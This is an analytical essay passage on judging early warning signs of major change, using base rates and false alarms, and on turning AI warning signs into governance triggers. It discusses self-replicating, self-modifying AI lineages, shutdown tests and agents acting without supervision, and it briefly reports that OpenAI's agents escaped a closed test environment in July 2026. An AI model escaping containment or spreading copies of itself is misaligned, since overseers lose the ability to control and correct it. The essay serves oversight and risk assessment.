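Suppose there is a 1% chance that a change comparable to human intelligence is coming. Suppose also that a sign appears in 90% of cases in which such a change is coming, and in 10% of cases in which it isn't. In 10,000 cases, 100 lead to the change, and 90 of those show the sign. Of the 9,900 others, 990 show it too. Only 90 of the 1,080 cases with the sign lead to the change, so seeing it raises the chance from 1% to about 8%.

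The result depends much more on false alarms and the starting chance than on how many real cases the sign catches.

| Starting chance | Sign appears in real cases | Sign appears in other cases | Chance after seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. If another sign had the same error rates and was independent of the first, seeing both would raise the chance from 1% to 45%. But false alarms can share a cause. An investment boom, for example, could make a sector grow quickly and also cut the cost of copying. If half of the false alarms from one sign also showed the other, seeing both would raise the chance only to about 14%.

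Nobody knows the real error rates of these signs, because so few changes of this size have happened. A sign that appears in only half of real cases would still have a one in eight chance of appearing in three out of three. False alarms are easier to count in fields with more history. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that market variability rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) point out in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that in some kinds of system, warning signals always appear even though no abrupt shift ever happens.

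Testing warning signs only on famous past changes makes them look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in the simulations as a whole, because a run of bad luck can look like slow recovery. A researcher who examined only the collapses would have concluded that the warnings worked.

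Choosing toolmakers and scientific journals as test cases creates the same bias. A fairer test would include developments that looked promising but led to little, such as giant ships or the photosynthetic amoeba *Paulinella*. It would also define each sign before checking how the cases turned out.

### Forecasters' records

Experienced forecasters might weigh many signs better than a formula, but their past performance is hard to judge because old predictions are often vague. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) drew on an assessment of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought their record was reasonable overall, though Heinlein's was the weakest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong later asked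 volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they judged more than half false.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this difficulty by asking for probabilities of precisely defined events. In 2022 it asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030.

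AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, but both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

Moving every forecast earlier to correct for this would be a mistake, because some forecasts have predicted change too soon. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and von Foerster's equation gave an infinite population in 2026. A mathematics contest also has an agreed winner on a known date, whereas forecasting a rival to human intelligence means judging what such results would lead to. No forecaster has a record on that question.

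### Turning signs into triggers for action

A sign can be useful even if it is usually a false alarm. If it raises the estimated chance of a disaster to 8%, a precaution that would prevent the disaster is worth taking when the harm avoided is more than about 12 times the precaution's cost. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 environmental agreement, under which governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The cost-effectiveness condition matters because a false alarm that stops useful research also does harm.

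Agreeing on a series of checks and responses in advance is one way to limit that harm. *From capability uplift to capability governance* gives examples for AI and biology. If an AI agent can turn a general biological goal into a sequence of laboratory steps, evaluators should find out whether it only suggests ideas or can also order materials and control instruments. One response is to require human approval before the agent acts outside the computer. The extra check serves as a second sign, so the most burdensome responses can be kept for cases that show both signs.

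Rana and Singh propose something similar for evolvable AI. They would have evaluators ask whether an AI agent, together with its tools and surroundings, could form an evolving lineage. The assessment covers five properties:

- **Replication:** whether it can start new copies of itself.
- **Heredity:** whether changes to its memories, instructions or code persist in later versions.
- **Variation:** whether it can rewrite itself, combine with other models or make new tools.
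- **Selection:** whether rewards, market success or avoiding detection favour some versions over others.
- **Access:** whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They see this as urgent partly because of Continual Harness, a recent system whose agent can revise its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. Under their proposal, developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records showing where each version's memories, tools and other parts came from, and couldn't release a system that acquired cloud computing or deployed itself without supervision. Every variant would need a signature that the developer could revoke, and each system would have to pass shutdown tests planned in advance.

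The lineage records are the part of the proposal most useful for detecting a new adaptive change, because they would show whether improvements were passing from one system to the next without human choice. The thresholds are less complete, because they mostly prohibit particular abilities and don't specify how much copying or inheritance would let a population sustain itself.

Another useful sign would be the average number of surviving copies that each copy leaves. If that number is 0.9, then 1,000 copies shrink to about 5 after 50 generations. If it is 1.1, they grow to about 117,000. Evaluators could measure it in a closed test environment, though such environments can fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

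A number above 1 would show that the population could persist. To find out whether it could also become more capable, evaluators would have to check whether later generations could solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. Someone who modifies a public model in secret may keep no lineage records, so regulators would still need ways to detect copies spreading across computers they don't control.
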